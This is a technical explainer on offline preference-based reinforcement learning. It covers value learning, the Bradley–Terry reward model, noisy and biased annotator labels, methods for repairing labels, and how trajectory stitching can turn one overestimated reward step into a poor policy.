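# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning with biased preference labels

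## How a policy is learned from recorded behaviour and pairwise preferences

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an agent from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and a much smaller set of judgements, in which an annotator compared two recordings and picked the better one. The agent does not act in its environment during training, and nobody writes a formula for scoring its behaviour. The approach suits tasks such as robot control, where trial runs with a partly trained machine are expensive or dangerous, and where people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it. It combines offline reinforcement learning with learning rewards from human preferences, and has the difficulties of both.

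### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. For a robot finding its way through a maze, the state $s$ is its position and velocity, and the action $a$ is the force it applies along each of two axes. Transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ give the chance of each next state, which is assumed to depend only on the current state and action (the "Markov" assumption). A starting distribution determines where the robot begins, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses a simulated maze of this kind, in which the true reward rises as the robot nears a fixed goal.

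A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule for choosing actions. Following it produces a trajectory, and the discounted sum of the rewards along that trajectory is the return:

$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots$$

The aim is a policy with the highest expected return, that is, the highest average of $G$ over the trajectories it produces.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the robot follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. If the robot had the correct $Q$ for the best policy, it would only have to pick the action with the highest value at each junction.

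Many algorithms estimate $Q$ by temporal-difference (TD) learning. For every recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ they move the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards a target,

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Using one estimate to correct another in this way is called bootstrapping. Information about the goal spreads backwards through the maze, step by step, until it reaches the start. It can also pass from one recorded run to another at any state they share. This allows stitching, which means joining parts of different trajectories into one that no robot followed in full.

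### Why recorded data is hard to learn from

In the offline setting, the robot can learn only from its dataset. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) argue in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that most real-life reinforcement learning problems are offline, because experiments in the task environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly.

The problem comes from the maximum in the TD target, which is taken over every possible force, including those that no recorded run contains. If the runs only ever went left or right at some junction, the maximum still considers a hard diagonal push there. A neural network will return a value for that push, but no data point keeps the value close to the true one. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The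 network can overestimate or underestimate such values, but the maximum selects the highest estimate, so mostly overestimates enter the target.

Suppose going left is worth 5 and going right 3, but the network estimates 9 for the diagonal push, which in fact drives the robot into a wall. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no reward on the way, the state before the junction gets a value of 8.1 instead of 4.5, and the state before that gets about 7.3 instead of about 4. The robot will therefore head for the junction and drive into the wall. An agent that could still practise would try the push, get no reward and lower the estimate, but an offline agent can't run that trial. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a further feedback loop. Because neural networks are smooth, raising the values of actions near the unseen one can raise its value too, which then raises the next round of targets.

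Fujimoto, Meger and Precup showed how severe this is with a simulated one-legged hopper. They trained two agents side by side with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one of them had collected the data by acting. The other did much worse in every trial. In another run they supplied a million transitions from an expert, and the offline agent soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, while its value estimates diverged. Excellent behaviour in the dataset therefore doesn't prevent the problem by itself, because the data contain so little information about what happens when an agent acts differently.

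Later algorithms restrain either the values or the policy. Three of them recur throughout the preference-based literature.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, works on the values. It adds a penalty to the usual TD loss:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right).$$

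Here $D$ is the offline dataset and $\mu$ is a distribution that favours actions with high current estimates. Minimising the penalty lowers the estimates for actions that $\mu$ favours and raises those for recorded actions. Under the assumptions of the analysis, and with $\alpha$ large enough, the policy's estimated value is with high probability no higher than its true value. This is a form of pessimism, which means valuing a policy by a low estimate that is consistent with the data.

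Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns without evaluating unseen actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit $V(s)$ to the values of recorded actions only, using the asymmetric squared error $|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$, where $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. At $\tau = 0.9$, an action better than $V$ gets nine times the weight of one worse than $V$. If left and right are equally common at the junction, $V$ settles at $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 4.8$, close to the value of the better recorded action, and the unrecorded diagonal push has no effect. IQL then fits $Q$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$ and trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those whose $Q$ exceeds $V$.

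TD3+BC is the simplest. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an existing online algorithm, and changed what the policy maximises to

$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the action in the data. The second term is behaviour cloning, or plain imitation, and $\lambda$ sets how far a high value may pull the policy away from the record. Apart from normalising the states, they changed nothing else, and the result matched far more elaborate methods in less than half the running time.

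### Comparisons in place of rewards

Everything so far assumes that each recorded step comes with a reward. For many tasks nobody can write a suitable reward function, and a careless one can lead to behaviour that scores well but that nobody wants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons instead of a hand-written reward function. Their agent trained online while people watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The team fitted a neural network reward function to these answers and trained the agent to maximise the reward. The agent's new behaviour then supplied the next clips. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. On Atari games, where the team used 5,500 answers, the results were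 more mixed.

The same paper gives reason for caution about doing this offline. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training, results were poor. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played very long volleys. The researchers explain that the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so early clips reveal only part of the reward. They concluded that feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

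Offline preference-based learning gives up that interplay. Shin and colleagues proposed Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), which draws the clips from the offline dataset itself and so removes the need for a simulator or physical trials. OPRL still selects which pairs to label. Several reward networks predict which clip in each candidate pair the annotator will prefer. If a fraction $p$ of them predict the first clip, the pair scores $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the networks split evenly. The annotator then compares the clips in the highest-scoring pair. Much of the later work skips this selection and starts from a preference dataset that someone else has already labelled.

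In one demonstration, the recordings contained only journeys between random points in an open maze. One of the researchers gave preferences for counter-clockwise motion, and the trained robot circled the maze indefinitely, although no recording contained a complete loop.

### The two phases, step by step

The standard method first learns a reward function and then learns a policy. It starts with pairs of segments $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2)$, which are short sequences of states and actions cut from the offline dataset. An annotator's label $y$ is 1 if they prefer the first segment, 0 if they prefer the second and 0.5 for a tie. The two segments usually start from different states, so the annotator may have to compare a clumsy segment near the goal with a skilful one far from it.

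To get from labels to rewards, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. It makes the log-odds of preferring one segment equal to the difference between the two summed rewards:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\right)}.$$

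The learned reward $\hat r$ is a neural network, and training adjusts it to minimise the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels in the preference dataset:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)} \left[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right].$$

Suppose the robot heads for the goal in the first segment and drifts along a wall in the second. Each segment has three steps, and a half-trained network scores them as follows.

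| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Second segment | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The sums differ by 1, so the model gives the first segment a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, of being chosen. If the annotator chose it, the loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, and the slope of the loss with respect to each step's reward has size 0.27. If the annotator chose the second segment, the loss is about 1.31 and the slope has size 0.73, so the correction to the network is stronger. A mistaken label therefore causes the strongest corrections on pairs that the network was already ranking correctly.

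A comparison does not determine the reward at each step, because only the sums enter the formula. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1.5 for the first segment would give the same probability as 0.5 at every step. Adding the same constant to every step of both segments also changes nothing, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The size of the rewards does matter, since it encodes how consistent the annotator is. Doubling every number in the table raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. Some versions of the formula, including the one in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), divide the sums by a temperature to control this. The formula also leaves out discounting, which amounts to assuming that the annotator does not care when in the segment the rewards come.

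Once the network fits the labels, it assigns a reward $\hat r(s,a)$ to every transition in the offline dataset, including those no annotator saw. The result looks like an ordinary offline reinforcement learning problem, and practitioners use a standard algorithm to solve it, commonly CQL or IQL. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that these algorithms make no allowance for errors in the predicted rewards. The algorithms restrain departures from the recorded actions, but a recorded action can itself have an inflated reward, and the TD target then carries the excess back to the values of earlier states and actions.

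### How few labels there are

How much this matters depends on the number of labels relative to the amount of recorded data. On the smallest maze, Shin and colleagues had a million recorded transitions and needed only 15 comparisons to nearly match the performance they got with the true reward. Fifteen comparisons were not enough on a larger maze. They suspected that comparing paths is a poor way to convey a goal when the destination matters more than the route. For a simulated running robot, they started with 50 pairs and added ten per round.

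Later benchmarks use slightly more pairs. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses human-labelled sets for locomotion and hand manipulation, with 500 pairs for two of the datasets and 100 for the others, and segments of 100 steps. Tu and colleagues use 2,000 pairs labelled by crowdsourced annotators. Yang and colleagues treat 2,000 as standard and test their own method with as few as 200. In a dataset of a million transitions, 2,000 pairs amount to one label for every 500 steps, and each label records a choice between two clips without directly rating any single step.

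Many preference labels come from scripts rather than people. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a script computes the labels from the true reward on every dataset but one. Shin and colleagues did the same in their main benchmark comparisons. Scripted labels make experiments cheap and repeatable. They also remove label bias, the systematic tendency of annotators to favour something other than the true return, unless the experimenter builds mistakes into the script.

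## Biased labels, noisy labels and errors of the reward model

A reward learned from comparisons can differ from the true reward for four reasons. Annotators are at fault in only two of them.

| Source of error | What goes wrong | Effect of more labels of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Annotators sometimes pick the wrong segment, with no pattern to their slips | The slips average out |
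| Label bias | Annotators consistently favour something other than the true return | The learned reward becomes more firmly wrong |
| Wrong model of choice | Annotators judge well, but not by adding up rewards as the Bradley–Terry model assumes | The error stays |
| Estimation error | The labels are sound but too few to pin down the reward at each step | The error shrinks |

Papers that propose to correct "reward bias" often use the term to mean estimation error. Tu and colleagues trace the bias to limited feedback, the difficulty of dividing credit among the steps of a segment, and the approximation errors of neural networks. All of these arise even when every annotator answers faithfully. In an example from Yang and colleagues, which uses a simulated two-legged walker, a script computed the labels from the true return, yet the fitted rewards clustered in the middle of the range and matched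 the true ones poorly. A method that corrects estimation error may do nothing about labels from annotators who prefer the wrong behavior.

### Random flips and a shared liking for speed

Take a pair in which a faithful annotator would choose the better segment with probability 0.8. If one answer in five then goes into the record the wrong way round, at random, the better segment wins with probability

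$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

A flip rate $\varepsilon$ turns a preference probability $p$ into $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. This still rises with $p$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so the pairs keep their order and the better segment remains more likely to win. The main effect is that more labels are needed. For example, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers a probability of 0.8 to 0.68. At 0.8, a majority vote among seven independent labels picks the better segment about 97% of the time. At 0.68, it takes about 23 labels to do as well. Flips also compress the learned rewards. With the same flip rate, the probability can't exceed 0.8 however large the difference in return, so the Bradley–Terry fit understates large differences more than small ones.

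Now remove the flips, and suppose instead that all annotators like to see the robot move fast, much as people who rate chatbots may like long answers. Let $\Delta G$ be the difference in return between the two segments and $\Delta f$ the difference in speed, summed over the steps. The annotators choose according to

$$\ln \frac{P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)}{P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)} = \Delta G + 0.8\,\Delta f.$$

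If the first segment is better by 1 but slower by 2, the log-odds are $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$, and annotators choose it only about 35% of the time. If they had no preference for speed, they would choose it 73% of the time. Extra labels do harm here because they make the majority less likely to favour the better segment. With 11 labels, the majority favours it about 16% of the time, and with 101 labels, roughly once in a thousand times.

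The bias is also hard to notice. The maze robot's state includes its velocity, so a network can fit the true reward plus 0.8 times the speed. That function predicts new labels from the same annotators as well as any function could, so testing the reward model on held-out comparisons does not reveal the bias.

### Simulated annotators

Most experiments on label errors use scripts that imitate imperfect people. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, set the pattern with a family of simulated annotators for robot tasks. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace each segment's summed reward with

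$$\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

where $H$ is the length of the segment and $\beta$ sets how consistent the annotator is. A perfect annotator has $\gamma = 1$ and an infinite $\beta$, and so always picks the segment with the larger sum. Lee and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

- The stochastic annotator has $\beta = 1$ and sometimes picks the worse segment, mostly when the two are close.
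- The mistaken annotator reverses 10% of its answers, however clear the case.
- The myopic annotator has $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward ten steps before the end of the clip counts for only 0.35 of its value.
- The skipping annotator gives no answer when neither segment reaches a minimum return.
- The equal annotator declares a tie when the two returns are close.

Two algorithms that learn online both often did badly when tested with the mistaken and stochastic annotators. Skipped pairs and ties did not have this effect, and on a hard task with a four-legged robot they gave better results than perfect labels. A likely reason is that forcing a choice between two nearly equal segments makes their learned rewards differ too much.

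Of these annotators, only the myopic one errs in a consistent direction, and none favors speed or any other feature outside the true reward. Success on this benchmark is therefore evidence that a method tolerates mistakes and myopia, but it is little evidence that the method tolerates label bias. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) chose the mistaken annotator for their tests because it had done the most harm, and they expected a solution to the hardest case to adapt to simpler ones. However, a shared bias is a different case and may well be harder.

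### Judging by regret

The third row of the table concerns annotators who want the right thing but don't judge clips by their summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

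$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the value functions of the optimal policy. A segment with only optimal actions has zero regret, and any other segment has positive regret. The log-odds of preferring the first segment are the regret of the second minus the regret of the first.

The summed-reward and regret models can make very different predictions. Suppose a vehicle receives a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches its destination. A clip of two moves towards the destination and a clip of two moves away from it both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split. Each move in the wrong direction receives −1 and adds another move to the journey back, so its regret is 2, and the clip's total regret is 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the clip heading towards the destination about 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues also compare a car speeding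 towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The car heading for the wall has the higher summed reward within its clip.

The researchers tested the idea with 50 people recruited online, who compared short journeys of a delivery van on a grid. Before labelling, the subjects learned the reward function as amounts of money and drove the van themselves. The test is informative because the subjects knew which reward to pursue and the researchers dropped those who had misunderstood the task. Over 1,812 preferences, the average prediction loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's answers also varied with the values of the start and end states.

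The gain is moderate and comes from one small grid world. Both models led to nearly optimal policies with a tenth of the labels or more, and the regret model's advantage was clearest with about 18 to 90 labels. The comparison also favoured the summed-reward model, because the team collected a second batch of pairs purely to help it. Without this batch, its policies did worse than random driving. However, the regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which becomes less plausible as tasks become harder.

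*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when annotators judge by regret but the learner fits summed reward. The two formulas have the same form, so the network learns the negative regret of each step, known as the optimal advantage, and the next phase treats it as a reward. With exact values this would do little harm, since an optimal policy would collect a total of zero and every other policy less. But the summed-reward formula does not determine a constant added to each step's reward. In a task that ends at a goal, a constant that makes every step slightly positive rewards the agent for never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model failed catastrophically in such tasks until they added a stopgap correction.

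They also found a case where perfectly consistent labels carry too little information to identify the better action. A safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either a positive reward or −10 with equal probability. An annotator who ranks the outcomes by reward prefers the positive reward to 0 and 0 to −10. These preferences are the same whether the positive reward is 9 or 11, but the risky action is better only when it is 11. An annotator who sometimes errs when outcomes have similar rewards provides more information, because the error rate shows how large the differences are.

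### Which step deserves the credit

Chance outcomes cause another problem when the learner has to divide a segment's reward among its steps. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a gamble that leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time. A safe action always leads to a neutral state and is the better choice. The example's preference dataset holds four comparisons, all correct according to the true reward. Two prefer a winning gamble to the safe action, one prefers a winning gamble to a losing gamble, and one prefers the safe action to a losing gamble.

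A network can satisfy all four labels by giving the good state a high reward and the bad state a low one. The labels then don't determine whether gambling scores higher or lower than the safe act, because each act appears in the training data only together with its outcome. When Gao and colleagues trained the standard reward model 500 times, every run reproduced all the labels, but almost half gave the gamble the higher reward. The annotators had made no mistakes, and checking the model's accuracy on their labels did not reveal the problem.

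If the policy learner counts the reward for the outcome along with the reward for the act, the two errors can cancel, and Gao and colleagues accept that ordinary training may still find the safe action. The split does harm when the learner uses a step with an inflated reward without the steps that accompanied it in the labelled segments.

Their remedy, Hindsight Preference Learning, makes the reward for a step depend on what came next in the segment. A gamble can then earn credit when it leads to the good state and none when it doesn't. To label the offline dataset, the method averages over the futures that could follow each step:

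$$\hat r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim f(z|s,a)}\left[\hat r(s,a,z)\right].$$

Here $z$ is a compressed description of a future, and the distribution $f$ comes from a network trained on the unlabelled recordings. Those recordings show how often gambles lose, which the four comparisons misrepresent. On human-labelled data for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, the method scored 70.9, compared with 14.1 for the standard reward model and 78.5 for the true reward. On a second dataset for the same task, it scored only 33.1, compared with 13.8 and 83.4. The scores varied widely between runs.

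Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, had earlier relaxed two assumptions at once. Their model scores a segment by a weighted sum

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t,$$

in which the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything up to step $t$ and the weight $w_t$ on the entire segment. People notice striking moments, and the weights let a few steps decide a comparison. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged "ant", the weights spiked when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped over. Across four such mazes with human labels, policies trained on these rewards averaged 49 points, against 20 for the standard model and 59 for the true reward. The policy learner receives only $\hat r_t$, so the weights help to fit the labels and then drop out. Nor does the advantage extend to every task. In the tests by Gao and colleagues on the pen, Preference Transformer scored 11.2 on the first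 dataset, slightly below the standard model.

Other methods use outside information about which steps matter. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) estimates the importance of each state with a model that predicts how the environment evolves, and divides the predicted return among the states in proportion. This recovered on average 20% more reward on one set of manipulation tasks and 15% more on a set of control tasks. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a few expert demonstrations and uses similarity to their steps to judge which steps matter. These methods all reinterpret the labels but treat them as correct, so if annotators like speed, better credit assignment identifies the fast steps more accurately and does not remove the bias.

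### Human labels that contradict the benchmark

In June 2026 Yang and colleagues published a direct comparison of human labels with a benchmark's own reward, using two datasets for the pen task in Adroit, a set of simulated tasks for a robotic hand. The human preferences contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. The team treats these figures as noise rates.

To test the effect of such noise, they reversed a growing share of the scripted labels on tasks for a four-legged robot. As the share neared 50%, all the preference-based methods they compared did worse, and their own method, which fits no reward model, had a smaller lead. They infer that poor labels are the main limit on their results on the pen task.

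The inference is doubtful because random mistakes added to sound judgements would produce contradictions less than 50% of the time, the rate expected from labels unrelated to the reward. A true rate of 60% would mean that annotators tended to prefer the segment with the lower return. Chance may explain part of the excess, since datasets of this kind are small. If 100 pairs were labelled by coin toss, the probability of at least 60 contradictions would be about 3%, and of at least 55 about 18%. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also describes the Adroit reward as sparse, so many pairs may differ very little in return. A contradiction in such a pair is weak evidence of a mistaken label.

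Policies trained with these labels still perform well. Yang and colleagues report scores of 70 and 89 for their method on the two datasets, and 76 and 75 for the method in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. The recordings include human demonstrations, so some of the policies' skill may come from those rather than from the labels. But Gao and colleagues scored only 36 and 31 when they trained a policy just to imitate the preferred segments.

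Another explanation is that the annotators were judging something other than the benchmark's reward. The labels come from a collection that Kim and colleagues released. According to *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, the collection's protocol defines desirable behaviours and instructs annotators to label accordingly. It does not ask them to estimate the reward. For the tasks in their own paper, Kim and colleagues, who are experts in robotics, did the labelling themselves and still found high rates of disagreement with scripted labels on every task. In the ant maze, they considered which way the ant was heading, while the script only added up rewards within the clip. They concluded that tests with scripted annotators can mislead.

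Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that changing only the wording of the question put to annotators could bring their choices closer to those predicted by summed reward or by regret, although the effect was not significant in every setting. They also cite evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system.

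Whether a contradictory label counts as an error therefore depends on the aim. The pen labels may be badly biased if the aim is a high benchmark score, but they may be a better guide than the benchmark reward if the hand is meant to do what the annotators had in mind. We can't tell from the percentages whether the labels are wrong, because they don't show why anyone preferred a given segment.

### Repairing the labels

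Methods that work on the labels themselves need a way to tell bad labels from good ones. For random errors, they can use the loss early in training. Neural networks tend to learn patterns that hold across many examples before they memorise exceptions, so a label with a high loss at that stage is probably wrong.

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, turns this into a rule. Suppose that the loss on correct labels never exceeds $\rho$. The network then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong answer. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

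$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, this bound is 2.35. RIME keeps labels whose loss is below a threshold based on the bound and reverses those whose loss is above a second, fixed threshold. It makes the first threshold more lenient early in training and when losses vary widely, to avoid discarding good labels on unfamiliar behaviour. Because early filtering mistakes would build up, it also pretrains the reward network on a measure of each state's novelty. In online robot tasks with randomly reversed labels, RIME outperformed the existing methods it was compared with.

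The same rule would work against correct labels if the annotators like speed. For example, a segment might be better by 1 but slower by 5, so that the log-odds of choosing it are −3. If one annotator chooses it anyway, a network that has learned the annotators' taste gives that label a loss of 3.05, well above 2.35. The filter may then discard or even reverse one of the few labels that agree with the true return.

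*Similarity as Reward Alignment* notes that RIME is also difficult to use offline, because it needs new preferences as the policy improves and an offline preference dataset is fixed. The paper's method, SARA, breaks up the pairs and pools all preferred segments in one set and all rejected segments in another. It learns a single numerical summary of the preferred set and rewards behaviour for its similarity to that summary, so one mislabelled pair has little influence. When the team randomly flipped labels in human-labelled datasets, on top of any errors the annotators had already made, SARA's results stayed stable up to a flip rate of 20%, while individual competitors lost up to 73% on some datasets. At 40%, every method got worse. However, if most of the preferred segments are fast, the summary includes speed, and pooling does not remove it.

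Corruption-robust offline methods make a weaker assumption about errors. They assume an adversary can change any labels, up to a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the dataset, and look for a policy whose worst-case loss stays within a bound that grows with $\varepsilon$. This covers systematic errors in principle, but the bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small. In the first speed example, bias lowered the chance of choosing the better segment from 73% to 35%. An adversary would have to change 38% of the labels on such pairs to have the same effect. These methods also need a value for $\varepsilon$, and it is impossible to tell from the labels alone how many of them a shared bias has changed. Even when the bound holds, it limits the policy's loss but doesn't recover the true reward.

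Annotator models use disagreement between people to estimate how reliable each person is, or what each person tends to favour. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites a disagreement rate of about 25% among human labellers and puts realistic error rates between 5% and 38%. If two people err independently and equally often, a disagreement rate of 25% implies that each is wrong about 15% of the time. But if everybody overrates speed to the same degree, the bias adds no disagreement, and the model treats the shared view as correct. Such models can also need many labels. According to Cheng and colleagues, one that represented diverse preferences used about 100 times as many as their own experiments.

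Correcting a shared bias requires information that the labels don't contain. Labels that favor speed, for example, look the same whether people want speed or are merely swayed by it. If someone knows that speed should not count, the reward model can include a separate term for speed, which the learner can drop before training the policy. A few labels from more careful annotators could also help, provided those annotators don't share the bias.

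Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how annotators choose instead of correcting the data. They showed some subjects each segment's summed reward or regret, and trained others to judge by one of these measures. Both interventions brought choices close to the intended preference model. Showing the values requires knowing the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept, but training is possible in practice. However, when trained subjects judged segments in a new domain, their answers no longer followed either model, possibly because the task had tired them. Neither intervention changes what people consider a good outcome, so they can reduce the mismatch between people's choices and the assumed model, but not a bias such as a liking for speed.

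## How stitching turns one overestimated step into a bad policy

A policy learner can use a learned reward to stitch recorded trajectories together as well as to rank them. It can join the beginning of one trajectory to the end of another, producing behaviour that no single recording contains in full. Much of the value of offline reinforcement learning comes from this ability, but it also means that a single overestimated step can spoil a policy even when every preference label is correct.

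### What stitching makes possible

In experiments by Shin and colleagues, a robot learned to circle an open maze by stitching, although none of its recordings showed a full orbit. Many of the recordings included a stretch of counter-clockwise movement, and the policy learned to pass from one stretch to the next. In a user study, all six participants taught the robot nearly the same orbit.

The team also trained policies on 1,000 random recordings of a pole hinged to a moving cart, each 200 steps long. In an average recording, the pole swung counter-clockwise with the cart in view for 72 steps. A policy trained on preferences for that motion maintained it for 190 steps.

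When the reward is accurate, even random behaviour can be excellent training data. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained policies to schedule factory jobs. Policies trained on random schedules outperformed those trained on a genetic algorithm's much better schedules, because the random schedules covered more combinations of states and actions. The researchers link this result to two features of the task: all schedules for a given problem have the same number of steps, and the reward at each step exactly measures how much a decision delays completion. A reward fitted to a few hundred comparisons is not that accurate.

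### How TD learning joins recordings

TD learning stitches recorded runs together automatically, because runs that pass through the same state share its value estimates. Suppose one run reaches a junction and turns into a dead end, while another reaches the same junction and goes on to the goal. The target for the step into the junction uses the best continuation from either run, so the first run's opening moves get credit for an ending that only the second run had.

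Real recordings rarely share an exact state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in a room, whose path hardly ever does. In tasks with many dimensions, stitching therefore depends on a neural network giving similar values to similar states. An overestimate can spread the same way, from one state to others that merely resemble it.

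Joining recordings where their states look similar can also create moves that are physically impossible. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASTRO* that two positions may be a few centimetres apart but on opposite sides of a wall. Their method estimates how many steps separate two states, joins recordings where the gap is short enough, and adds the resulting trajectories to the dataset. It raised average scores by about a third on a demanding set of tasks.

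Bootstrapping alone can fail when a task requires joining many pieces of different recordings. In *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2025) grouped similar states from different recordings into the nodes of a graph and searched it for short routes. On the task that depended most on stitching, their method scored 88.3, while the best earlier method scored 1.0.

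### Why the Decision Transformer joins less

A return-conditioned sequence model learns by imitation, without a table or network of values. The best-known example is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict actions instead of words.

The method first computes the return-to-go at every recorded step, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the same recording:

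$$R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T.$$

A run with rewards 1, 0 and 3 has returns-to-go of 4, 3 and 3. Each recording then becomes a sequence

$$R_1, s_1, a_1, R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots$$

and the network learns to predict each action from the return-to-go and state at that step, together with a limited number of earlier steps $h_t$. For continuous actions, such as forces, training minimises the squared error

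$$\left(\pi(h_t, R_t, s_t) - a_t\right)^2,$$

averaged over the recorded steps. The network thus learns what usually happened next in runs that ended with a given return.

To run the policy, the user chooses a target return. The network proposes an action, the robot carries it out, and the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target before the network proposes the next one. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the initial target above the highest theoretically possible return, to push the network towards its best behaviour. In preference-based learning, the environment supplies no reward to subtract, so the program needs a substitute.

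The return-to-go limits stitching because it always comes from a single recording. If a run reached a good junction and then turned into a dead end, its opening moves keep the low return of that run. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) worked out the consequences in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* With unlimited data, the learned policy for a target return $R$ is

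$$\pi(a|s,R) = \beta(a|s)\,\frac{P_\beta(R|s,a)}{P_\beta(R|s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the policy that produced the recordings. If no run that took action $a$ in state $s$ went on to earn $R$, the probability of that action is zero. The researchers conclude that such models can't stitch in general, however much data they have.

Experiments with known rewards show the harm to the policy. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2022) compared CQL with the Decision Transformer on four mazes where the robot received a reward only at the goal. A score of 100 represents an expert policy.

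| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 217 | 196 |
| Small | 95 | 31 |
| Medium | 42 | 8 |
| Large | 50 | 2 |

CQL and the Decision Transformer performed similarly in the open maze, but CQL did much better wherever there were walls. Yamagata and colleagues then removed a growing share of the best trajectories from data on the one-legged hopper. CQL generally did better than the best trajectory left in the data, while the Decision Transformer never did.

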